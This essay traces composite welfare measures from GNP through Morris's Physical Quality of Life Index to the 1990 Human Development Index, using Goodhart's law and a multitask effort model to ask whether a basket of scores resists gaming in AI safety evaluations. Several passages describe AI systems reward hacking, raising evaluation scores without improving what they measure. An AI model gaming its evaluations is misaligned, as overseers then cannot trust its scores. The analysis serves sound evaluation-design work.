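# From GNP to the Human Development Index, and whether a basket of measures protects AI safety evaluations from gaming

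## How a measure fails when it becomes a target

A composite index is a single number made by rescaling several measures and combining them with a formula. Economists began building such indices for countries in the 1970s because they were unhappy with national income as the measure of progress. In 1990 the United Nations Development Programme launched the best known of them, the Human Development Index, which combines health, schooling and income. People who evaluate AI models now do something similar when they rank them for capability or safety, sometimes by a single score and sometimes by a basket of scores.

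One common argument for a basket of measures is that it is harder to game than a single number. The economists who built the country indices were instead concerned that national income left out too much of what makes a life go well. An index can include more of those things and still be easy to game. This history is useful for AI mainly because money and prestige later came to depend on some of these figures, so we can see what happened.

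### National income as a stand-in for welfare

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the thing they care about. Many social statistics are proxies. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator as a set of statistics that stands in for something "not directly measurable", and welfare is one example.

The usual proxy for welfare was gross national product (GNP) per head. GNP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country's residents produce in a year, while gross domestic product (GDP) counts production inside the country's borders. The official U.S. figures began as statistics collected during the Depression. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), Senator Robert La Follette wanted more federal spending and needed to know where it should go. His 1932 Senate resolution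 ordered a study, which the economist Simon Kuznets ran. The Senate received the resulting report, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), in January 1934.

Kuznets warned his readers straight away that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred" from its national income, a line quoted in The Guardian's *The man who invented GDP*. PRIME's *Origins of National Income* reprints his complaint that people took a 30 percent fall in national income for a 30 percent fall in welfare, and thought a country with double the income of another was twice "as well off". It also records that his estimates left out unpaid work in the family and illegal trades. In an encyclopaedia entry described in Columbia University Press' *“National Income” in the Encyclopaedia Of the Social Sciences*, he still allowed that income per head could indicate economic welfare, provided one also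 looked at how people shared it.

By 1937 Simon Kuznets wanted to subtract spending that did people no service, starting with armaments. According to the economist Diane Coyle in Econlib's *Highlight from Diane Coyle's GDP* (2014), he lost because the president would soon want a measure of the country's total capacity to produce that didn't fall whenever the government bought weapons. Jorgenson (2017), in *Production and Welfare*, argues that people then used the production figure to measure welfare because the accounts contained no measure of it.

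Stanton's *The Human Development Index* (2007) traces the theoretical justification for adding up incomes to the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins persuaded many economists that nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Economists therefore could not add up satisfaction across a country, but they could still add up money. They argued that if total income grows, the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off. Amartya Sen raised a strong objection to this argument. If the winners do compensate the losers, the hypothetical is unnecessary, and if they don't, it is unclear why the result counts as an improvement. Adding up money also treats a dollar as worth the same to a rich household as to a poor one.

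GNP per head would be a weak proxy for welfare even if nobody had a reason to inflate it.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found a different problem with the money supply targets that central banks began to set in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with incomes. Britain changed its system of monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of the old relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property crash could explain some of that. But according to an account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the very measures the banks had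 chosen as targets.

At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart stated the observation as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as an offhand remark and had limited evidence for it. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came from Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

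Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, had reached a similar conclusion from quite different material. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with noticing the problem first. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a number for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more likely the number is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

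Where superiors judged police departments by their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved, the rate became a worse guide to police work and justice suffered too. A burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell also noticed that people around Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, although officials guarded the vote far more elaborately. Votes decided jobs, money and power, while politicians had hardly used the census until recently.

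### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for. They call the goal G and the measure M, and imagine a regulator who keeps only the options whose M is above some threshold.

Regressional failure requires only noise. If M equals G plus an error, the options with the highest M tend to have lucky errors as well as a high G. The top scorer in an exam, for example, is usually both able and lucky. If ability and luck follow bell curves of equal spread, someone who scores 20 points above average is expected to be only 10 points above average in ability. Picking the top scorer is still the best choice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same equation to show that the shape of the error's distribution matters a great deal. Bell-curve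 errors do little harm. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of G, a higher M goes with a lower G among the highest scorers.

Extremal failure happens when optimising for high values of M takes a system outside the range where anyone has checked the relation between M and the goal. A wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limit. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can predict where that relation will break down, and conclude that developers need to limit how hard they optimise.

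Causal failure happens when people change a measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. In a teaching dialogue from Lancaster University, policymakers try to slow population growth by restricting the sale of wedding rings. The policy fails because couples marry anyway, and people can have children without a ring.

Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard example, British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras.

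*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be much use, and that regressional error does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection may be hasty, because each central bank had chosen the measure of money with the steadiest record. That steadiness was probably partly luck, so some of the breakdown Goodhart saw would have happened even without pressure on the measure.

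Gaming means raising a score without improving what it stands for, or while harming it. It covers adversarial failures and deliberate causal ones, but regressional and extremal failures can occur even when everyone acts honestly. A broken correlation looks much the same whatever broke it, so in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of language-model evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) ask for evidence of the mechanism before anyone assigns a failure to one of the four categories.

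### Narrow, redundant or gamed

Critics of an index often fail to distinguish three complaints: that it is too narrow, that it is redundant, and that it can be gamed. A measure is too narrow when it leaves out part of what matters to people, as GNP leaves out unpaid care. It is redundant when it ranks things almost as an older, simpler measure does. If a new welfare index ranked a hundred countries in nearly the same order as income per head, its extra components would add little information about how the countries rank. Gaming differs from both problems because it depends on what people do once they have a stake in the score.

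Listing what a measure omits shows whether it is narrow, and comparing two rankings shows whether one is redundant. Neither method reveals gaming, which requires an outside check after people have a stake in the result. A component can look redundant and still be worth keeping. Two school tests that agree in ordinary years may diverge once teachers start drilling for one of them. That gap is a useful warning, but only as long as no teacher's pay depends on the second test.

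Anyone who wants several measures also has to decide how to present them. A dashboard shows them side by side and leaves readers to decide how much each one matters. A composite index combines them into one number with a formula chosen in advance. That formula sets a trade-off rate, which is how much one component must rise to offset a fall in another and keep the total the same.

In 1956, V. F. Ridgway compared workplaces that used several separate measures with those that combined them into a weighted composite. According to Martin's summary in *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, people who face separate measures have to guess whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another, and they can relieve the pressure on one by slackening on another. Explicit weights reduce that temptation, but a composite that the US Air Force used still led to antagonism between crews, lower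 morale and distorted communication.

Campbell assumed that using several indicators, all recognised as imperfect, would ease the corruption problem. Ridgway doubted it. Manheim and Garrabrant lean towards Ridgway's view in a footnote, remarking that multiple metrics follow similar dynamics, but they analyse only the single-metric case.

### Ten units of effort and four tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) helps clarify the disagreement with a model from labour economics. In the model, an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. In one of the paper's examples, critics of tying teachers' pay to test scores say teachers will stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and giving students practice in speaking and writing.

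The result assumes that effort is a single stock the worker can move freely between tasks, and that a worker on a fixed wage will willingly do a certain amount of work, divided as the employer asks. Under these assumptions, any bonus on the measured task leads the worker to move all effort out of the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays no bonus at all, even when the measure is good.

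In this example, a worker has ten units of effort to divide among four tasks. Each unit of honest effort adds one point to a task's score. A task's value to the employer is the square root of the honest effort spent on it, so the first units add the most value, and the total value is the sum across the four tasks. In the last three rows of the table, the worker can also fake task 1, where each unit of effort spent faking adds two points to the score but no value.

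| What the employer pays for | Honest effort on tasks 1, 2, 3, 4 | Effort on faking | Score that earns the pay | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0 | none | 6.32 |
| Task 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Sum of tasks 1 to 3 | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33, 0 | 0 | 10 | 5.48 |
| Task 1, with faking | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Sum of tasks 1 to 3, with faking | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
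| Lowest score of tasks 1 to 3, with faking | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 2 | 4 | 4.00 |

The fourth task gets 2.5 units under the fixed wage and nothing under any bonus. Widening the bonus from one task to three raises the employer's value from 3.16 to 5.48, but the whole gain comes from the two tasks added to the basket. If the fourth task is essential, so that the others are worth nothing without it, widening the bonus doesn't help, because the employer gets zero value either way.

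The even split in the third row also depends on equal pay per point, which leaves the worker indifferent between the three tasks and willing to divide the effort as asked. If the employer pays slightly more per point on task 2, the worker puts all ten units of effort there, and the basket again works like a single measure.

Faking does more damage when it is easy. Under the summed bonus, the worker can earn 20 points by faking task 1 but only ten by honest work, so tasks 2 and 3 get no effort either, even though nobody can fake them. A single component that is easy to fake can therefore ruin a summed measure. Basing the bonus on the lowest of the three scores limits the harm, because a high score on task 1 no longer makes up for low scores on the others, but it doesn't help task 4.

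Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a real case of this kind of faking. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. They note that when manipulation wastes resources, an employer has to weigh that loss against the honest work that a bonus brings.

The zeros in the table come from the assumption that effort moves freely between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that if work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, the case for a bonus gets stronger. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI systems and relaxes the assumption in another way. In this version, both the score and the designer's real aims shape the agent's behaviour, so the unmeasured task usually gets some effort, though less than the designer would choose.

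Whether a wider basket helps the fourth task depends on the size of the bonuses. Suppose the square-root values stay the same, the four tasks are equally valuable, and the score and the real aims get equal weight. A bonus on task 1 worth as much as the task itself then leaves the fourth task with 1.43 of the ten units. Adding the same bonus to tasks 2 and 3 cuts that to 0.77, because the fourth task now competes with three better-paid tasks instead of one. If the employer instead divides the original bonus among the three, the fourth task gets 1.58 units, which is slightly more than under the single measure but still well short of the 2.5 it would get without bonuses.

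## The Physical Quality of Life Index, which left income out

The Physical Quality of Life Index (PQLI) combines infant mortality, life expectancy and literacy into a score from 0 to 100 for each country. Morris David Morris developed it in the 1970s at the Overseas Development Council, a Washington research organisation concerned with poor countries, and published a full account in a 1979 book. The index has no income component. Morris wanted people to read it beside GNP per head to see whether a country's income was leading to longer lives and basic schooling.

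### Earlier indices

Several international bodies had already tried to improve on GNP. In 1966 Jan Drewnowski and Wolf Scott, at the United Nations Research Institute for Social Development, published a Level of Living Index for twenty countries. It covered physical needs such as nutrition and shelter, cultural needs such as education and leisure, and income above a basic minimum. The World Bank's *The Search for a Suitable Yardstick*, a chapter in a 1981 book on basic needs, explains that the index was hard to use because many countries had no figures on leisure time or on how many people had savings. Drewnowski and Scott had to approximate even for their twenty countries.

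A second team at the institute, led by D. V. McGranahan, started with 73 indicators and in 1972 published an index of 18, half social and half economic. The team chose the 18 partly because they correlated well with the other indicators. The index closely tracked GNP per head, with an r² of 0.89 (1 is a perfect fit). Cutting it from 18 indicators to 10 hardly changed the ranking of countries.

In 1973 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used six social variables to predict GNP per head for 82 developing countries. Two years later the UN's Economic and Social Council ranked 140 countries by their average rank on seven indicators. Two were social, literacy and life expectancy, and the other five were economic, including energy and the number of telephones. The result was close to the ranking by GNP, unsurprisingly, since richer countries buy more telephones and burn more fuel. In 1977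 an OECD paper concluded that GNP per head "still appears to be the best measure" of development.

### What aid planners wanted

By then many aid agencies had changed their goals. The International Labour Organization (ILO) prepared a report on development strategy for a conference in June 1976. According to *Planning to Meet “Basic Needs” Some Methodological Problems*, the ILO proposed that countries aim to meet certain basic needs of their poorest 20 percent, and argued that redistributing income would let them do so considerably sooner. In the United States, the government's aid agency spent about 80 percent of its development assistance on the basic needs of poor people in poor countries, according to *Memorandum From the Special Representative for Economic Summits (Owen) to President Carter*.

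An agency with that aim learns little from GNP per head. Stanton quotes Morris as writing that planners and donors who cared about who benefited needed "not only new planning strategies but also additional measurement systems".

James Grant, who led the Overseas Development Council, also wanted targets. He proposed a joint programme of rich and poor countries to run until about the end of the century. In *A Fresh Approach to Meeting the Basic Needs of the World's Poorest* (1978), he expected it to bring the poorest countries to an average life expectancy above 65 years, fewer than 50 infant deaths per thousand births, and literacy above 75 percent. Those three thresholds together score 77 on Morris's scale. An international group under the economist Jan Tinbergen had suggested a basic needs target for 2000 that also equals 77, according to Sumanasekera's *Measuring the Regional Variation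 of the Quality of Life in Sri Lanka*. Morris thought a scale with a fixed top was useful for setting achievable objectives. He was therefore offering planners a target as well as a description, although he chose the index's components because of what GNP left out.

### How Morris chose the components

Morris's main rule was that an index should measure results, such as infant deaths, rather than inputs, such as the number of doctors. Doctors may all work in the capital or treat only the rich, so a country can have more of them without better health. The World Bank chapter adds that a country whose people are already fairly healthy shouldn't feel pressed to have as many doctors as one with serious disease. Morris also thought that input measures are culturally biased, because they favour particular ways of meeting a need.

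According to Soysa (1981), in *Community Health and Development*, the index also had to allow comparison between countries with different cultures and values, and it could not hold poor countries to the standards of rich ones. Available data also limited the choice of measures. By the 1970s, according to Steckel, in *Physical Quality of Life Index*, nearly all countries routinely reported infant mortality, life expectancy and literacy, but not housing or clean water.

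Morris also wanted the index to reflect how widely people shared in progress. A few very rich families can greatly raise a country's average income, but they can't do the same for average life expectancy, because nobody lives for 500 years. The literacy rate also rises only when a larger share of people can read.

Measuring results instead of inputs makes one kind of gaming harder. A government could raise its score on an index of inputs by hiring doctors and enrolling children, even if nobody became healthier or learned to read. Measuring results prevents this, although a government could still lower its reported infant mortality by leaving deaths uncounted.

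### The formula, and two countries

Morris rescaled each component to run from 0 to 100 between two goalposts, a minimum and a maximum that he fixed in advance. Zero stood for the worst performance of any country since 1950, and 100 for the best he expected by the end of the century. For infant mortality the goalposts were 229 and 7 deaths per thousand births. For life expectancy at age one they were 38 and 77 years. Literacy needed no rescaling, because it is already a percentage. The calculation is:

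- Infant mortality index = (229 − infant deaths per thousand births) ÷ 2.22
- Life expectancy index = (life expectancy at age one − 38) ÷ 0.39
- Literacy index = percentage of people who can read
- PQLI = the sum of the three indices ÷ 3

A higher infant mortality rate is worse, while higher values of the other two components are better. Morris therefore had to reverse the infant mortality scale before averaging, which the formula does by subtracting the rate from 229.

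Because the ends of each scale are fixed, a country's score changes only when its own figures do. A component can also fall outside the scale. Sri Lankan women in 1921 had a life expectancy at age one of 36.6 years, which gives an index of −3.6.

The table applies the formula to two countries, using World Bank figures for 1980 from *A Comparative Measure of Welfare Among Small Countries* (Nissan and Caveny). Those figures give life expectancy at birth, which must be converted to life expectancy at age one. If *q* is the share of babies who die in their first year, and those babies live 0.2 years on average, then life expectancy at age one is (life expectancy at birth − 1 + 0.8*q*) ÷ (1 − *q*).

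| | Jamaica | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| GNP per head | $1,040 | $26,850 |
| Infant deaths per thousand births | 10 | 50 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 73 | 71 |
| Life expectancy at age one | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| Literacy | 90% | 56% |
| Infant mortality index | 98.6 | 80.6 |
| Life expectancy index | 89.1 | 91.6 |
| Literacy index | 90.0 | 56.0 |
| **PQLI** | **92.6** | **76.1** |

The United Arab Emirates had about 26 times Jamaica's income per head but scored 16 points lower on the Physical Quality of Life Index. Literacy accounts for about 11 of those points. If the infant mortality scale were not reversed so that fewer deaths earn a higher score, the Emirates' higher infant mortality would raise its score and shrink the gap to less than five points.

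Morris's first study had found even larger contrasts. Brown University's *Professor offers fresh approach to measuring condition of world's poor* (1996) reports that the richest Middle Eastern oil producers scored in the low 30s, while Sri Lanka scored 82 and the Indian state of Kerala 68. The Emirates' higher score in 1980 may largely reflect real progress, since infant mortality there had fallen from 135 per thousand in 1960 to 50.

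### Objections to the components

Critics complained that the index counts health twice, because infant mortality and life expectancy are highly correlated. Part of the overlap is arithmetical, since infant deaths lower life expectancy at birth. Morris removed that part by using life expectancy at age one, which covers only children who survived their first year. This choice changes the comparison in the table, where Jamaica is two years ahead at birth but a year behind at age one.

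The correlation remains because many of the conditions that kill infants also kill older people. Two thirds of the score depends on death rates. Policies can affect the two components differently, which is one reason to keep both. The World Bank chapter suggests that better nutrition may mainly help people over the age of one, while educating women may reduce infant deaths.

The data were also weak. Countries defined the same indicator in different ways and often relied on small surveys, so some of the differences between countries came from how the indicators were measured. Sri Lanka's literacy rate, for instance, covered everyone aged ten and over. If children are more literate than their grandparents, counting from age ten gives a higher rate than counting from fifteen. The figures that Nissan and Caveny used have no 1980 literacy rate for Oman or Libya.

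Jamaica's infant mortality also looks doubtful, since the same source gives 11 for Ireland and 12 for New Zealand. If the true figure was 30 and life expectancy at age one stayed the same, Jamaica's score would fall by three points but remain well ahead of the Emirates'.

Other critics objected to what the index leaves out. Among the omissions, Steckel mentions the material side of life. Later indices covered more. The International Human Suffering Index of 1987 included income and personal freedom among its ten measures, and in 1991 the economist Daniel Slottje combined twenty indicators, arguing that three were too few to capture the quality of life. The World Bank chapter called the name a misnomer, because life expectancy measures how long people live but not how well. In the chapter's joke, life in the early stages of development had gone from Hobbes's "nasty, brutish, and short" to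 "nasty, brutish, and long".

Morris accepted that his three components left out many things one might want to know. He defended them as central to the well-being of the poorest people, a narrower claim than "quality of life" suggests. Soysa quotes his two arguments for leaving out income. Extra income may go mostly to people who are already well off, and even if the poorest do get a share, nothing guarantees that it will improve their physical well-being. Soysa gives the example of some poor countries where families with rising incomes switched from breast milk to substitutes, and infant mortality went up.

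Neither argument shows that income is unimportant to poor people, who may want it for things other than health and schooling. The better reason for leaving it out is that Morris intended the index to complement GNP. If the index included income, a rich country could neglect literacy and still score well, and the contrast between Jamaica and the Emirates would be harder to see. The case for leaving out freedom is weaker, because GNP doesn't measure freedom either.

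### Objections to the average

The most serious objection in the World Bank chapter was that equal weights had no apparent rationale. Equal weights also hide trade-off rates set by the goalposts. One point on the literacy index is worth the same as 0.39 years of life expectancy at age one, or 2.22 infant deaths per thousand births. A country could therefore lose 3.9 years of life expectancy and keep the same score if its literacy rate rose by ten percentage points, though nobody had asked people in poor countries whether they would accept that exchange.

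Changing the top or bottom of a scale changes how many points each unit of an indicator adds to the score. A life expectancy of 60 years scores 57 on a scale from 40 to 75 years, but only 33 on a scale from 40 to 100. Morris acknowledged that the extremes he chose affected where countries were placed.

Sri Lanka in 1971 and Kuwait in 1980 both score 79 on the index, but the tie depends on how much weight literacy gets. Averaging men and women, about 78 percent of Sri Lankans could read, compared with 60 percent of Kuwaitis, but Kuwait had lower infant mortality and nearly five more years of life expectancy at age one. Sri Lanka would lead by more than four points if literacy counted double, and Kuwait would lead by nine if it didn't count at all.

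The World Bank chapter suggested that a composite index might be unnecessary if its components move together, since any one of them would do; undesirable if they diverge, since an average would hide the differences; and impossible to construct properly without defensible weights. It proposed instead a short list of core indicators for needs such as health, education and water, with better data and separate figures for rich and poor. Hicks and Streeten (1979), in *Indicators of development*, had also found social indicators the most promising supplement to GNP. For readers who insisted on one number, the chapter proposed life expectancy at birth.

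The argument for separate indicators is strong, since anyone comparing Kuwait with Sri Lanka needs to see all three figures. Life expectancy alone is a worse substitute, because it would have put the Emirates almost level with Jamaica and missed a gap of 34 percentage points in literacy. Components that give similar results for most countries can still give different results for the unusual ones, which Morris most wanted to point out. His single number also reached an audience that a list of indicators might not have. By the end of the 1970s, newspapers had taken it up, and the World Almanac and the OECD's aid committee had published it.

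### Progress without growth

Morris kept collecting data, and by 1996 he had figures spanning three decades. According to Brown University, he found that in most countries where many people lived on less than a dollar a day, the economy had shrunk since the 1970s or had barely kept pace with population. Infant mortality, life expectancy and literacy had improved anyway. He also found that the quality of life had risen faster for many of the world's poorest people than for people in some of the richest countries.

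The comparison with rich countries needs care, because a country that already scores 95 can gain only five more points. Morris had devised the disparity reduction rate to deal with this. It is the percentage by which a country closes the gap between its score and 100 each year. Between 1946 and 1953 Sri Lanka's score rose from 41 to 64, so the gap fell from 59 points to 36, or by about 7 percent a year. The finding that scores rose while incomes stagnated, which could not be seen in GNP per head, doesn't depend on this correction.

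Morris credited the gains mainly to poor people's own skill and organisation, and little to the World Bank or the US aid agency. An index of results can't show who deserves the credit, because it records that fewer infants died but not why. Sumanasekera attributes much of Sri Lanka's rapid gains after 1946 to a campaign to eradicate malaria.

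## The first Human Development Index, 1990

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) published its first Human Development Index in 1990. Like Morris's index, it averaged three rescaled components, but it used income per head instead of infant mortality. Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist who directed the work, wanted a number that could replace GNP, whereas Morris had wanted people to read his index alongside it.

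### Haq's single number and Sen's doubts

The theory behind the index came from Amartya Sen, a friend of Haq's since their student days. Sen judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and to be, which he calls their capabilities, rather than by what they own or how satisfied they feel. Stanton illustrates the difference with an example from Ingrid Robeyns. Two women may own the same bicycle, but it is of little use to the one who never learned to ride, or who lives where women may not cycle without a male relative. Having a choice also counts, because someone who is fasting and someone who has no food are both hungry, but only the first could have eaten.

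On this view income is a means, and how much it helps people depends on their health, their surroundings and the rules they live under. Sen declined to list the capabilities that matter because he thought people should choose them democratically, but an index can't be built without such a list.

Haq's reasons were more practical. *Pioneering the Human Development Revolution* (Gasper, 2011) recounts that he helped design Pakistan's growth-first economic plans in the 1960s. Total income grew fast, but real industrial wages fell by a third and unemployment rose. Haq publicly rejected his earlier views in 1970, ran programmes on poverty and basic needs at the World Bank, and spent much of the 1980s as a minister in Pakistan. Meanwhile, the meaning of "human development" was changing. *Making a Measure* (Engerman, 2025) reports that until the mid-1980s the phrase often meant training a better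 workforce, which treated people as a resource for the economy.

In the summer of 1989 Haq repeatedly telephoned Sen to recruit him for a new annual report. Sen at first saw no point in a crude composite index when the report would print many separate figures. Haq replied that they needed a single number "of the same level of vulgarity as GNP" but "not as blind to social aspects of human lives".

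In *A Decade of Human Development*, Sen (2000) later explained his objection to single measures by comparing GNP with utilitarianism, the doctrine that only happiness or the satisfaction of desires is valuable in itself. In his account, utilitarians won many of their arguments by persuading people that there could be only one thing to value. Once people accept that, it is hard to argue for anything other than happiness, since nobody can plausibly claim that misery doesn't matter. Income became the dominant measure in economics in much the same way. The objection applies to any single number, including Haq's.

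Sen nevertheless helped to build the index, and called himself "perhaps, the principal author". He still thought it "a great mistake to concentrate too much" on it, because the merit of the approach lay in looking at many things at once. Gasper thinks Haq meant the index to open political debate, not to be a precise measurement. If so, Haq was probably right that a table of separate figures would not have had the same effect. But governments have a reason to improve a number that attracts attention, and neither Sen's argument nor Haq's dealt with that.

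### The 1990 formula

In UNDP's *Human Development Report 1990*, Haq's team measured how far each country fell short of a target in life expectancy, adult literacy and income. They chose life expectancy because people value a long life and because it tends to go with good nutrition and health. They called literacy a crude reflection of education, but also a person's first step in learning. They used income per head to represent the resources needed for a decent living, such as land and credit, because few countries had data on those resources. They adjusted income for price differences between countries.

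For each component, the goalposts were the worst value in any of the 130 countries and a target. The calculation has two steps:

- Shortfall = (target − actual value) ÷ (target − worst value)
- Human Development Index = 1 − the average of the three shortfalls

UNDP's own worked example is Kenya:

| Component | Worst value | Target | Kenya | Kenya's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 41.8 years | 78.4 years (Japan) | 59.4 years | 0.519 |
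| Adult literacy | 12.3% (Somalia) | 100% | 60% | 0.456 |
| Logarithm of income per head | 2.34 ($220, Zaire) | 3.68 ($4,861) | 2.90 (about $790) | 0.582 |

Kenya's life expectancy shortfall, for instance, is (78.4 − 59.4) ÷ (78.4 − 41.8), or 0.519. Kenya's three shortfalls also happen to average 0.519, so its index is 1 − 0.519, or 0.481.

Because the index uses the logarithm of income, equal percentage gains in income raise it equally. Doubling income adds about 0.075 whether a country starts from $500 or $2,000, so each extra dollar adds less as a country gets richer. UNDP justified the logarithm by arguing that people do not need "excessive financial resources" to live decently. Income above $4,861, the average official poverty line in nine industrial countries, adds nothing to the index.

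UNDP kept income in the index, although its report described income as a means and not an end. It argued that life expectancy and literacy reflect the capabilities people have formed, while income reflects the choices they have in using them. This answers Morris's worry that extra income may not improve anyone's health, because income now represents choice in general. It is a weaker answer to his other worry, that the extra income may go to people who are already rich, because UNDP still used each country's average income.

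The team knew that average income hid inequality. Correcting for it lowered Brazil's income per head from $4,310 to $1,852, below Costa Rica's, which fell only from $3,760 to $2,180. But fewer than a quarter of the 130 countries had a standard measure of income inequality, and many of those estimates were unreliable, so the team left distribution out of the index. They also left out political freedom, for which nobody had a simple measure. Literacy was the only measure of education until schooling was added in 1991, and the literacy figures often came from censuses held once a decade.

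### Sri Lanka, Brazil and Saudi Arabia

UNDP introduced the index with examples of countries where income was a poor guide to how people lived. The last row of this table repeats the 1990 calculation with only life expectancy and literacy.

| | Sri Lanka | Brazil | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNP per head | $400 | $2,020 | $6,200 |
| Life expectancy | 71 years | 65 years | 64 years |
| Adult literacy | 87% | 78% | 55% |
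| Infant deaths per thousand births | 32 | 62 | 70 |
| Human Development Index | 0.789 | 0.784 | 0.702 |
| The same without income | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The separate figures strongly support UNDP's case. Sri Lankans lived six years longer than Brazilians and were more likely to be able to read, on a fifth of the income. Yet the index gives the two countries nearly the same score. Once the team had adjusted for prices, Brazil's income was close to the $4,861 ceiling, so it got nearly the maximum score for income, which offset its shorter lives and lower literacy. Saudi Arabia's income was above the ceiling, which lifted its score from 0.55 to 0.70.

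Much the same happened to Jamaica and the United Arab Emirates. They were 16 points apart out of 100 on Morris's index, using 1980 figures, but scored 0.824 and 0.782 on the new one. Some of that narrowing may be real progress in the Emirates, and the two indexes use different goalposts, but counting income clearly contributed.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the index is for. Brazilians could on average buy more than Sri Lankans, which is a reason to include income in a rough summary of people's opportunities. As Sen expected, the separate columns are more useful for judging whether a country is turning its income into longer lives and wider literacy.

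### Was it just income again?

UNDP also published a graph of the index and GNP per head for 130 countries. The GNP line stayed nearly flat across most of the countries and then rose sharply, while the index climbed steadily. UNDP took this as evidence that there was "no automatic link" between a country's income and its human development.

In *The Human Development Index: “Handle with Care”*, the economist Allen Kelley (1991) argued that the comparison was unfair. Economists had long assumed that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. Kelley noted that no teacher of development would tell students the Swiss were 165 times as happy as Ethiopians because their income was 165 times as high. When he redrew the graph using the logarithm of GNP per head, the gap between the lines almost vanished. The exceptions were mainly oil exporters and some socialist countries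 with good health and schooling, which specialists already treated as special cases. He concluded that the index added only modestly to what a simple adjustment of GNP would show.

Mark McGillivray reached a similar verdict the same year in an article that called the index "yet another redundant composite development indicator". He found a correlation of 0.889 between the index and GNP per head, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Squaring 0.889 gives 0.79, so differences in GNP per head account for about four fifths of the variation in the index across countries. Earlier critics had called Morris's index redundant because of a correlation of 0.776. A higher correlation is to be expected for the new index, since income makes up a third of it.

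Kelley and UNDP had both sorted the countries twice, once by the index and once by income, and drawn a line through each sorted list on a graph. At any point along the horizontal axis, the two lines therefore usually show different countries. Suppose three countries score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on the index, and the logarithms of their incomes are 4, 3 and 2. The richest country has the lowest score, but sorting each list separately produces two lines that rise in equal steps and match perfectly. In reply to Kelley, Stanton redrew the graphs with figures for 2003, keeping each country's two values together, and found a great deal of scatter around the general upward trend.

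Her criticism is correct, and it also undermines the graph UNDP used to argue the opposite. The criticism doesn't affect McGillivray's correlation, which compares each country's index with its own income.

Cahill (2005), in *Is the Human Development Index Redundant?*, found that the components are so highly correlated that an index made from any two of them tracks the full index very closely. This can be viewed favorably, as meaning that the index is insensitive to its weights, or as meaning that it is largely redundant.

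The critics had the stronger case about ranking the whole world. But the unusual countries matter here, as they did for Morris's index, and McGillivray and White (1993) found in *Measuring development?* that the index's contribution differed markedly between groups of countries. Sri Lanka matched Brazil with a fifth of Brazil's GNP per head, which a ranking by income would not show. Kelley's point that specialists already knew the exceptions is fair, though Haq was not writing mainly for specialists. The critics' complaint has since come up about AI safety scores that rise with general capability.

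### Goalposts that moved

The first index took its goalposts from the current year's figures, so a country's score could change even if nothing in that country had changed. If Japanese life expectancy had risen by a year, Kenya's index would have fallen by about 0.004.

Kelley's example was Sierra Leone. Life expectancy there rose from 32 years in 1960 to 42 in 1987, but the country was still at the bottom, so the index would give it no credit for the extra ten years. When Kelley lowered the life expectancy target from Japan's 78 years to 73, the average for developed countries, 22 countries moved from UNDP's "low" class of human development to "medium", and ten more moved from "medium" to "high". On the figures above, Kenya's score would rise from 0.481 to 0.509 and cross the line at 0.5, with no change in its life expectancy. Raising the income ceiling from $4,861 to $12,952 moved only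 nine countries between classes. Kelley found so small an effect disquieting too, since such a large difference in income surely affects people's choices.

UNDP changed the formula several times in response to its critics, and fixed the goalposts in 1994.

| Year | Education component | Income component | Goalposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Adult literacy | Logarithm, with a ceiling at $4,861 | Taken from current figures |
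| 1991 | Literacy and average years of schooling | Counted in full up to a poverty line, then steeply discounted | Taken from current figures |
| 1994 | As in 1991 | Discount starts at the world average, $5,120 | Fixed: 25 to 85 years of life, 0 to 100% literacy, 0 to 15 years of schooling, $200 to $40,000 |
| 1995 | Literacy and school enrolment | As in 1994 | Fixed: enrolment from 0 to 100%, and the income minimum lowered to $100 |
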